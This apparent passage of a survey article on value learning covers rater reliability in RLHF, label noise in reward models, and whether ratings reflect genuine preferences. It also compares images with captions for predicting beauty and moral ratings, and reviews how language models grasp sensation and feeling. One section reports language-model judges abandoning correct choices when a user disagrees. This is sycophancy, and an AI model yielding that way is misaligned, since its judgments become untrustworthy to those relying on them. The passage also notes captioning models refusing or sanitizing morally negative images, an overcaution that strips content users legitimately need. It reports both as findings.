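| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% | Detail about Columbus found only in that reply |
| The reply shown in its place | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps found only in that reply |
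| Neither in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 69 cases in the second row make the 91 percent hard to interpret. Wu counts them as undetected and suggests that the participants remembered their choice without recognizing the swap. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original choice as a detection. If all 69 cases met that standard, the detection rate would be 43.5 percent instead of 9. Some of these participants may have written what they remembered without rereading the page. Either way, they had their original reasons. Only the 42 cases in the third row clearly show people making up reasons for a choice they had not made.

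Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterward. Nine described the manipulation in the questionnaire although they had never objected to it. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a company, because a rater who notices and says nothing provides the same wrong data as one who doesn't notice. But in ordinary RLHF work nobody switches the replies after the rater clicks, so the dataset contains the rater's original choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence against trusting written justifications than against trusting the labels. A company that asked raters to justify their choices to catch mistaken clicks would probably miss many of them.

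The sample was also small. Wu gives a range of 86 to 94 percent, but this treats the 200 swaps as independent. Each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Professional raters may behave differently, and their screens often keep both replies in view. The participants had no personal stake in the replies, and people notice swaps more often when they know or care about the options. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 percent of the swaps.

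In the same experiment, Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This suggests that many of the pairs were close calls, or that people judged them by different standards.

### Language models as judges

AI models also serve as raters, so Wu tested whether they keep better track of their choices than people do. Fifteen models each chose one reply from each of 200 pairs and gave reasons. The experimenter then congratulated the model on preferring the reply it had actually rejected, and asked it to elaborate.

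Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants because they could reread their earlier answer in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, without reasons, four models became significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. But six models caught nearly all the false statements with or without their earlier reasons, so not all language models have this weakness.

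Disagreement was much more effective than misinformation at getting models to change their choices. In another condition, the experimenter correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, said the other was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. Across the 13 models tested this way, the median rate of switching was 91.4 percent. Many of them could correctly identify what they had chosen but abandoned it anyway. This is a serious weakness in a judge that someone can argue with, but it matters less when a program collects only the first answer. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these rates may not apply to the stronger models released since.

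### How wrong labels affect the reward

Wu's third experiment measured what happens to a preference model when some of its labels are wrong. The training data were 160,800 pairs from the same dataset, with the labels reversed at random in up to half of them. Wu trained two kinds of model, DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

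The test used 8,552 other pairs with their labels unchanged. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply the higher score. The reward margin is the average amount by which that reply's score exceeds the other's. DeBERTa's margin fell by half when about 16 percent of the training labels were wrong, and Gemma's fell by half at about 33 percent. Accuracy fell only slightly. DeBERTa's dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 percent reversed.

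The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the two measures diverge. If one reply leads another by 2 points, raters should choose it about 88 percent of the time. Reversing 16 percent of the labels at random lowers this to about 76 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.15 points. The better reply still has the higher score, which is all that accuracy measures.

A smaller margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking, and a developer could partly compensate by scaling up all the scores. But reversing 10 percent of the labels also changed the rankings. DeBERTa trained on those labels ranked about 11 percent of pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Roughly 6 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

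Wu then used the preference models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the winners with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and it disappeared at 50 percent, because the labels are then random. Yet the model trained on those random labels still gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates rose, so a developer who looked only at its scores would think the system was improving. That model had also come to rely more on the length of replies.

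Errors in the closest pairs had the largest effect. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs, about 40 percent of DeBERTa's preferences changed, compared with 23 percent when Wu reversed the clearest pairs. This matters because people are most likely to be unsure about close pairs. But a rater who guesses will still be right about half the time, whereas Wu made every one of those labels wrong, so the result is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of the effect of uncertain raters.

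These findings don't show how many labels in real datasets are wrong. The 91 percent from the swap experiment measures only how often people fail to object to a substitution that real raters never face. Wu estimates that the dataset contained 10 to 15 percent noise before the experiment added more.

### Unstated preferences and missing ones

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should find out whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked again months later. They distinguish four things a rating might be:

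- **A genuine preference** stays much the same over time and when the wording changes, and fits the person's other views and behavior.
- **A constructed preference** takes shape when someone asks. It depends on which considerations come to mind, so another occasion or wording may produce a different answer.
- **A non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to respond.
- **A measurement artifact** comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater who did not read the reply.

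Researchers looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which the researchers called a non-attitude. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

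Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases, or 57 percent, as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57 percent does not apply to ratings in general. In their wider search of PRISM for closely matching prompts scored by the same person, the scores differed by less than 15 points in 80 percent of pairs. The classification also depends on the researchers' opinion of whether anyone could have a stable preference about a given reply. They classified all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but their coding rules made that result likely.

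They also tested the effect of wording, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. That person may have firmly objected to sabotaging reactors but failed to recognize the second request as sabotage.

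The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests, so inconsistency does not simply cancel out when developers average ratings. But the consistent raters are not necessarily right, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would improve a preference model.

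Their categories help distinguish a tacit preference from the absence of a preference, which people often confuse. If a person can't explain her choice, that is evidence that her preference is tacit, but not, by itself, that she had none. People who see a shaded disc as a bump cannot report that they assume light comes from above, yet they see the bump reliably. Similarly, a rater who keeps choosing warm replies to panicking users may have a firm preference for warmth, even if the only reason she can give is "the tone".

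The stockings show that a choice can also have a hidden cause without expressing a preference about the thing chosen. Position strongly influenced people's choices, but the stockings were identical, so nobody could have had a good reason to prefer one pair. To expose this, the researchers would have had to rearrange the stockings, because the same bias would have produced the same answer if they had repeated the question with the order unchanged.

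A developer can tell whether a rater has a stable preference only by repeating the comparison after some time, switching the order of the replies, and changing details that should not matter. If a rater fails to notice that the reply she chose was swapped for another, that does not show her preference is unstable, because she may forget which reply she chose and still choose it again. Wu did not ask participants to repeat their original choices and lists the stability of preferences over time as a subject for future work.

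The answer affects what a developer should do next. If a preference is stable but tacit, more choices will help a system learn it, but better explanations may not. If someone has no preference between two greetings, more ratings of greetings will mostly add noise, so the developer can leave them out. Constructed preferences are harder to deal with. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who chooses one reply in 75 percent of contexts, and accept that it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But it is reasonable only if the contexts differ in ways that ought to matter. A rater's choice reveals something about her values if it changes when the reader is a child, but not if it changes when the replies swap positions.

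## What is lost when an image is described in words

A language model that reads about a sunset or a shove has only the writer's words. The writer may have left out some of what affected her, especially if she could not name it. Researchers can measure this loss for photographs by giving one program the picture and another a description of it, then comparing how well each predicts what people felt about the picture.

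### How the comparison works

The researchers start with images that many people have rated, for example for beauty on a seven-point scale.

1. A vision network processes each image, and the researchers record its features, the numbers that the network computes along the way. A language model processes a caption of the same image, and they record its features too.
2. For each set of features, they fit a linear model, which predicts the average human rating as a weighted sum of the features. They use ridge regression, a method that penalizes large weights so that the model does not simply memorize the examples.
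3. The linear model predicts ratings for images it has not seen, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real averages.

They keep the final model simple on purpose. If a weighted sum predicts the ratings well, the features must already contain the relevant information in an accessible form. A poor prediction is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or present in a form that a weighted sum cannot use.

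Even a perfect model could not match the averages exactly, since a different group of raters would have produced slightly different ones. Researchers therefore often report the share of explainable variance, which is the part of the variation in human ratings that a perfect model could predict, given how far raters agree:

share explained = r² / r_split²

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and r_split measures how well the average ratings from two random halves of the raters match, adjusted for the size of the full group. If r is 0.85 and r_split is 0.988, the share is 0.7225/0.976, or about 74 percent.

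### Beauty in 900 photographs

*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, each rated for beauty by 100 to 110 people. The vision-only networks had learned from images without labels or captions. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, had learned to match images with the text that accompanied them. Other programs wrote the captions.

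| What the linear model had to work with | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Photographs, average of 18 vision-only networks | 61% |
| Photographs, best vision-only network | 75% |
| Photographs, a CLIP network trained with captions | 83–85% |
| Captions alone, various caption writers and language models | 39–60% |
| Captions alone, as a count of each word | 19% |

CLIP's lead over the vision-only networks suggests that language helps a network learn what people find beautiful. But CLIP was trained on 400 million images and texts that OpenAI has not released, and the people who wrote those texts probably called some of the images beautiful. For a fairer test, the researchers compared networks with the same designs, trained on the same 15 million images. Adding caption matching to visual training raised the score by about 7 percentage points, but replacing visual training with caption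 matching made no reliable difference.

They also traced where the information was lost. When they fed CLIP's image features into GPT-2, an early language model, without turning them into words, GPT-2's features still predicted about 85 percent of the explainable variance. When GPT-2 instead wrote a caption from the image features and then read only that caption, its features predicted 39 percent. More than half of the useful information was therefore lost when the image features were put into words.

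### Moral ratings of 2,941 photographs

Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) made a similar comparison in *Visual moral inference and communication*, using the Socio-Moral Image Database. According to *MoralCLIP* (2025), the database contains 2,941 photographs, such as one of a soldier hugging a child, and 820,525 ratings from 2,716 people. They rated each photograph from blameworthy to praiseworthy, and rated how closely it related to each of the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care and authority.

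Microsoft's Azure AI generated the captions. The researchers fitted linear models to 80 percent of the photographs and tested them on the rest. They measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model predicts. They did not adjust it for disagreement among raters, so these figures are not comparable with the percentages for beauty.

| What the linear model had to work with | R², blameworthy to praiseworthy | R², average of all six ratings |
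|---|---|---|
| Caption, as a count of each word | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Caption, through CLIP's text network | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Photograph in gray | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Photograph in color | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Photograph in color and caption | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The average loss was only 0.04 when color was removed from a photograph, but 0.19 when a caption replaced the photograph. Most of what the captions lacked was therefore something other than color, perhaps facial expressions or how close people stood to each other. The loss from captions was smallest for authority, perhaps because authority often has visible signs with ordinary names. The words "soldier", "police" and "saluting" did stand out in the word counts.

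Adding the caption to the photograph improved the average by just 0.005. We can learn little from this about the value of language, because a program that writes a caption from a photograph can add almost nothing that the photograph lacks. A person who knew the story behind the picture could add a lot, such as who owns the wallet a man is taking from a bag.

One of the six ratings is a moral verdict, and the other five concern what a picture is about. The photograph's advantage over the caption was largest for the moral verdict.

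### Poor captions or poor readers

A low score for captions may mean that the caption writer left something out, or that the language model failed to use what was there. The beauty study contains evidence of both. With the same captions, GPT-2 reached 39 percent and SBERT, a language model designed to represent the meaning of whole sentences, reached 52 percent. With captions from a better program, SBERT reached 60 percent. Some of the apparent loss therefore came from how the language model processed the captions, and Conwell and colleagues acknowledge that better descriptions might narrow the gap further.

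Captioning programs are also weak on moral subjects. *MoralCLIP* reports that most models refuse to describe morally negative images or sanitize their descriptions. Zhu and colleagues also tried Google's Vertex AI, but its safety rules prevented it from captioning some sensitive photographs. If a program describes an assault as two people in a street, the violence is missing because of a company's policy, not because language can't describe it.

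More recent work suggests that longer descriptions lose less. Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, asked GPT-4 to rate how pleasant and how stimulating 730 pictures were. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 for pleasantness and 0.72 for stimulation. GPT-4 did almost as well when it rated only its own detailed descriptions of the pictures. But this was an easy test, because naming a picture's subject was often enough to predict roughly how people felt about it. Over half of the pictures showed snakes, spiders or mistreated animals, while the positive ones showed babies, young animals and nature.

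*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of caption for 906 photographs of ordinary scenes. The shortest kind averaged 11 words and might describe a train coming down the tracks in the country. The longest averaged 37 words and might also mention the locomotive's yellow front, the blue tanker cars, the rusty tracks and the cloudy sky. Five language models, all trained only on text, then processed the captions.

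The best combinations of caption and language model were only slightly worse than vision networks at predicting activity in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to faces, bodies and places. They were better than every vision network tested at matching how people arranged 100 of the photographs by similarity. The choice of language model mattered more consistently than the choice of caption, which again suggests that some of the failures earlier studies attributed to words were due to the language models used to process them.

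Captions written by people did worst at predicting brain activity, though averaging five per photograph made them about as good as a single machine-written caption. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that tired or unmotivated online workers wrote hasty descriptions. If so, a rater's state can affect how they describe a scene as well as how they judge it.

Neither study tested beauty or moral ratings, and people can agree that two beaches are similar while finding only one of them beautiful. Repeating the beauty and moral comparisons with long captions and current language models would probably show a smaller gap than the original studies did, but it is hard to guess how much smaller.

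Long captions still lose information. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) checked detailed machine-written descriptions against a list of the objects in each photograph and found an exact match for 69 percent of the objects, though exact matching would also count a synonym as a miss. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o described photographs, and an image generator rebuilt the photographs from the descriptions. The three models used different color terms for an acorn, but none of the rebuilt pictures had its actual color. Here too, the captions were not the only source of error, because the generator ignored much of the detail in the richer ones.

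These gaps measure how much of the basis for a verdict is missing from a particular description, not how much of beauty or wrongness is beyond words. A caption such as "most people find this scene very beautiful" would predict the beauty rating well. Ordinary writing is full of such verdicts, but factual captions leave them out. A system trained on text can learn from written verdicts that people admire sunsets, but it needs the basis for those verdicts to judge a new sunset that nobody has described as beautiful.

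People often say that a picture mattered to their moral judgment. *MM-SCALE* (2026) pairs images with 21,977 possible actions that people rated for moral acceptability. For 10,309 of these actions (47 percent), raters reported relying mainly on the image rather than on the text or on both. Such self-reports can be wrong, and a good description of the image might have led to the same judgments.

### Predicting feelings without having them

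If words lose part of what a picture conveys, a developer can give the system the picture. The system still has no body or feelings, which would be a serious handicap if predicting human feelings required them. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 vision models on ratings of beauty, pleasantness and arousal (how stirred up a picture makes people feel). They used the OASIS photographs and a second set that included art, faces and architecture.

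Seventy-two networks trained only to recognize objects predicted 53.5 percent of the explainable variance on average. The best purely visual network reached 72.9 percent, and the best version of CLIP reached 87 percent. Every network trained on images did better than an untrained copy of itself, and networks trained without category labels did just as well as those trained with them.

Other researchers have found signs of emotion in networks built to recognize objects. Philip Kragel and colleagues adapted AlexNet, an object-recognition network, to sort images into 11 categories of emotion and called the result EmoNet (University of Colorado Boulder, *computer system knows how you feel*, 2019). They tested it on more than 25,000 images and movies. *Emotion Schemas are Embedded in the Human Visual System* reports two brain-scanning studies in which activity in people's visual cortex corresponded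 to EmoNet's output. According to *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, activity at the back of the brain distinguished the emotional categories better than activity in other regions of the cortex.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports that some units in a network trained only on objects respond selectively to emotional pictures. An untrained network had no such units. Strengthening these units improved the network's recognition of emotion more than strengthening randomly chosen units did.

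Kragel concludes that the visual cortex plays an important part in emotion, alongside the evolutionarily older brain systems usually credited with it. Conwell and colleagues suggest that perception shapes feelings more than many psychological theories assume. Their work gives good evidence that a picture's content largely determines how people feel about it on average, but much weaker evidence about how those feelings arise. A picture of a wound might nauseate nearly everyone, and the nausea might be why they rate it as unpleasant. A vision network could still predict the rating from the image alone, because the bodily reaction follows so regularly from what people see. EmoNet's match with the visual cortex does not show where the emotion arises, since the cortex may be receiving signals from the regions that produce it.

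The predictions also depended on human feelings. A network can learn to tell a snake from a puppy without preferring either one. The linear model then uses hundreds of human ratings to weight the network's features, and so learns that people like puppies more. This weakens the study as an account of emotion, but it is encouraging for value learning, where a preference model also combines features learned elsewhere with human judgments. A system evidently does not need to feel disgust to predict it, if people have supplied enough examples.

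### What an average hides

All these scores measure how well a model predicts average ratings. Suppose half the raters give a photograph of a bullfight 1 out of 7 and the other half give it 7, while everyone gives a photograph of a parking lot 4. Both averages are 4. A model that predicts 4 for both photographs gets a perfect score, even though it is wrong by 3 points for every person who rated the bullfight.

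Averages over a hundred people can be very stable even when the people disagree. For arousal in OASIS, the group's averages have a reliability of 0.96. A typical person's ratings correlate with everyone else's average at only 0.48, so that average accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in their ratings. A model could predict all the explainable variance in the averages and still miss most of what distinguishes one rater's feelings from another's.

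When Conwell and colleagues fitted the linear model to one person at a time, the average correlation between its predictions and the person's ratings was 0.43 for beauty, 0.40 for pleasantness and 0.38 for arousal. For beauty, it ranged from 0.67 for the most predictable person to −0.08 for the least, whose ratings ran slightly opposite to the predictions. People with unusual tastes were harder to predict, although they had rated as many pictures as everyone else. The models also did much worse on art, where people disagree most, than on faces or landscapes.

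Chatbots that accept images show the same pattern without any fitting to human ratings. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings of the OASIS photographs correlated with the human averages at 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.81 for arousal. But the ratings from 20 runs of GPT-4o varied less than ratings from 20 people would.

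In *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, Romeo and Testolin (2025) found similarly high correlations for a different set of pictures. These pictures are available only on request, so they were probably not in the models' training data. When rating emotions such as fear and sadness, GPT-4o made larger errors on pictures that people disagreed about. The models' explanations often described the ratings as guesses about how people would typically react. Some were written as if by a particular person, with reasons such as "I am hungry".

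A developer might try to recover individual differences by describing the viewer to the model. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) gave two models the age, gender, country and pre-session emotional state of each rater. The effects on accuracy were small and inconsistent. A few facts about a person may not be enough to predict her reaction to a particular picture, or the models may be unable to use them well.

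In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) found that models respond to a viewer's age, but mostly in the wrong way. They had 17 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate all 900 OASIS photographs, first with no mention of age and then as a young, middle-aged or older adult. When no age was mentioned, the typical model's pleasantness ratings correlated with the human average at 0.89. Overall, 16 of the 17 models rated the pictures as less pleasant when answering as an older adult than as a young one.

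The researchers compared these shifts with the ratings of 822 people aged 18 to 74. Much of the age difference in people's ratings depended on how pleasant a picture was overall, so the researchers removed that part and tested whether the models could predict the rest. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09. Uncertainty in the human data would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.60. The models agreed with one another about the effects of age much more than they agreed with people, which suggests that they share a stereotype.

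The error was clearest for 54 pleasant pictures flagged for sensitive content. Older participants rated them 0.44 points higher than younger participants did, but the models rated them 0.85 points lower when answering as older adults than when answering as young adults. Only 41 participants were 60 or older, so the size of the human difference is uncertain, but all 17 models got its direction wrong. Someone who checked only the correlation of 0.89 would have no reason to suspect the error, and might make a model's answers worse by telling it that the user is old.

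One possible remedy is to tell the model to avoid stereotypes, and another is to give it real ratings. Ridoy and colleagues gave a model the age differences that people had shown on other, similar pictures. This made it more likely to get the direction of a difference right, but on 600 new pictures its correlation with the human differences was still only about 0.1.

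## What language models learn about sensation and feeling from text

A language model could learn a good deal about sensation and feeling without having either, because it is trained on an enormous number of descriptions by people who have watched sunsets, been shoved and felt sick. Each description leaves something out, as a caption leaves out part of what a picture shows, but other descriptions may include it. Researchers test what models have learned by asking them about colors, smells, movements and emotions, and comparing their answers with people's.

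### The grounding dispute

Grounding is the connection of a word or concept to perception, action or feeling, rather than only to other words. Someone who has smelled roses and pulled up dandelions has a grounded concept of a flower. A model trained only on text learns which words appear near "flower", and some critics conclude that it cannot have learned what the word means.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that the question is still open and that critics often conflate two objections. The first is that people use words to influence what others think and do, whereas a model that predicts the next word has no such purpose. The second is that words such as "red", "furious" and "hungry" get their meaning from seeing, feeling or needing something.

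Pavlick describes two replies to the second objection. According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other words and from the inferences people make with it. People understand the phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037", though nobody can point to the baby. Even the names of ordinary animals may work this way. One study found that no observable property seemed to affect what children thought made an animal a raccoon.

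The other reply is that people borrow most of their grounding from one another. Pavlick mentions her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, whom almost none of her readers can have met. When readers use the name, it still refers to a real woman because they got it from someone who knew her. In much the same way, a language model gets the word "red" from the writing of people who have seen red things.

The grandmother example is weaker than it looks. Every reader has known other people and has some idea of what a family is like, so they need to borrow only a name. A language model would have to borrow everything at once, and it isn't clear that borrowing works for a learner with no first-hand concepts.

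Developers can work on value learning before philosophers settle this question. They mainly need to know whether a model's concepts are organized enough like people's for the model to predict what people will say and choose.

### Colors and directions

Pavlick's group tested whether language models could connect words to colors and directions after seeing only a few examples. The researchers represented the colors as numbers. A lost hiker who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west. Similarly, a model that has learned from text how color words relate to one another should need only a few examples to match the remaining color words to colors.

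The largest models did this clearly better than chance, though far from perfectly. In one test, the examples covered the primary and secondary colors and 54 shades of pink and red, such as crimson and salmon. The model could still find the right word for colors far from those shades, such as navy. An earlier study that Pavlick cites found that models arrange color words much as people perceive the colors. Some exceptions were words with other meanings, such as "orange" and "violet".

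Pavlick's group also used a simple linear transformation to convert the output of vision networks into input for a text-only language model, which then captioned the pictures. When the vision network had learned nothing about words, the captions were roughly right but confused similar things, such as a tennis racket and a baseball bat. The two networks evidently organized the world similarly enough for a linear conversion to work.

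These experiments suggest that text can teach a model how perceptual concepts relate to one another, but that the model needs some examples to connect them to anything outside language. The same may be true of feelings. A model could learn from novels that humiliation is closer to shame than to boredom, but still need data on people's choices to learn how much humiliation someone would accept to save an hour's work.

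### What people born blind know about color

Color is a good test of how far language can replace a sense, because touch and hearing reveal almost nothing about it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people with little or no sight from birth understood color concepts much as sighted people do. Pavlick cites research showing that children born blind develop language largely as sighted children do.

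This is good evidence that, by listening to others, people can learn a lot about a sensation they have never had, but it is weaker evidence about a system that has never had any sensations. Blind people have felt warmth, fear and hunger themselves, and as Xu and colleagues point out, they can learn through touch some of what others know by sight. A blind child can also ask questions and notice how people respond to her mistakes. Even if language can fill one gap in a person's experience, it may not be able to replace all of that experience.

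The people with congenital insensitivity to pain had a similar gap. They had evidently learned a lot about pain from how people talk about it, but they still needed someone to describe or express the pain in the situation they were judging.

Language models also learn much less efficiently than people do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. A model's success with color words therefore shows that the text contains the information, but not that a child could extract it the same way.

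### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues compared how four language models and people rated about 4,442 English words on 18 features. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven features were general, such as valence (whether the word stands for something good or bad), arousal (how exciting or calming it is) and how easy it is to picture. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hand or foot.

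The original questions about the senses and movement asked how much "you" experience something. The model kept answering that it had no biological body, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings". The study therefore measured how well models predict what people report.

To set a fair standard, the researchers measured how closely individual people's ratings agreed with one another. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that a model's agreement with individual people was lower.

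| Model | Trained on | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for all the matches on senses and movement, so the totals don't show how much the models differ. On touch, vision and use of the hands, GPT-4's answers agreed with individual people's answers more than people's answers agreed with one another, which can happen when a model predicts the typical answer.

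All four models met the standard on valence and arousal. GPT-3.5's average valence ratings correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. This is encouraging for value learning, because rating whether something is good or bad is closer to a value judgment than rating how it smells. People also write most openly about whether things are good or bad. But rating the word "funeral" as unpleasant is far easier than judging whether someone was right to miss a funeral.

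Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement was hardest. People may seldom describe how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More detailed descriptions of movement should help if the problem is that people write too little about it, but should help much less if a learner needs a body.

Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely connected with vision, including touch, and the strength of that connection accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement. It accounted for only 26 percent when Gemini was compared with PaLM. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI had not published, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from images.

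The text-only models had learned from more than ordinary writing. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with RLHF, which used ratings from people who could see, touch and move. Xu and colleagues think this had little effect, because a penalty kept the model close to the earlier version trained on text. They acknowledge that they could not check this because the companies do not publish enough about their models.

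In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise the more basic difficulty that language may already contain a great deal of sensory information, so learning from text and learning from the senses may not be cleanly separate. Models trained only on language can reproduce the associations people make between colors and adjectives. A low score on smell may then reflect how rarely English speakers describe smells, and it may not apply to every language.

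Rating a word by itself also leaves its meaning uncertain. A wooden table and a data table involve very different sensations, so Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, had people rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each. People's ratings changed with the sentence, and GPT-4's ratings aligned "reasonably well" with theirs. So even this older model could partly account for context when predicting sensory associations.

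### What comes to mind without asking

The prompts in all these studies specified which sense or feeling the model should consider, but people often think of feelings without being asked. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with and without such instructions.

In the first experiment, the models listed four things that each of 293 abstract nouns brought to mind. The word "art", for example, might make a person think of a colorful painting, a feeling of awe or a favorite concert. Another AI model sorted the answers into four categories: perception and action, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. The researchers then compared the mix of categories for each noun with the mix in people's answers from an earlier German study.

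The best model's mix correlated with people's at about 0.37, while a second group of people would have reached about 0.97. The models listed far more word associations than people did and far fewer feelings. They mentioned perception and action almost as often as people did, but for different nouns. Although the models came from several companies, they resembled one another more than they resembled people.

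A second experiment used 236 other abstract words and different categories. The models' best correlation was 0.36, compared with about 0.91 for people. Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap specific to abstract words, but the models did not do well on concrete words either, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.53 when people would have reached at least 0.92.

Some of the gap may come from the method. In the first experiment, people answered in German and the models in English. The AI model that sorted the answers agreed with a human coder only 67 percent of the time, though sorting by hand made little difference to the results for three leading models. The human figures also describe groups of people with different memories and interests. One person who repeated the task ten times, as each model did, might fall well short of 0.97 too. These problems could exaggerate the gap, but they are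 less likely to explain why so many models listed so few feelings.

The researchers then asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including color, taste and smell, emotion, morality and self-motion, and got very different results. The table gives the correlations between selected models' ratings and people's.

| Model | Listing what comes to mind | Rating, average of 14 dimensions | Rating, senses | Rating, self-motion |
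|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average rating score, 0.76. The paper gives two figures for what a second group of people would score, about 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix. So the model was either moderately below the human level or almost at it, depending on which figure is used.

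The sensory ratings weaken the more pessimistic reading of Xu and colleagues' results. Llama 3.1 70B, which takes only text, scored 0.73. The text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a model of similar size that also takes images, scored only 0.30. Text evidently contains enough information to predict many sensory ratings, even though GPT-3.5 and PaLM failed to predict them. However, the human ratings had been public for years, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

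Even large models remained weak on movement. One reason may be that people also find it harder to judge. In Trott and Bergen's study, a typical person's ratings correlated with the rest of the group's average at 0.64 for the senses but only 0.47 for actions. Chlapanis and colleagues also tested movement with a single dimension, "self-motion", which a model might take to mean things that move by themselves. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models don't know what bodies do.

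### Having information and using it

The contrast between listing and rating suggests that the models had much of the relevant information but did not mention it unprompted. Similarly, the vision models in the odd-one-out experiments detected most of the differences that people care about but gave them the wrong weight. A test that names the feeling it measures may therefore overestimate how much that feeling will affect a model's ordinary answers.

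Chlapanis and colleagues also analyzed two smaller Gemma models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features that researchers can try to interpret. Some features were more active for nouns that people rate as more sensory, emotional or social. For most dimensions, the best feature's activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, sometimes more strongly than the model's own ratings did.

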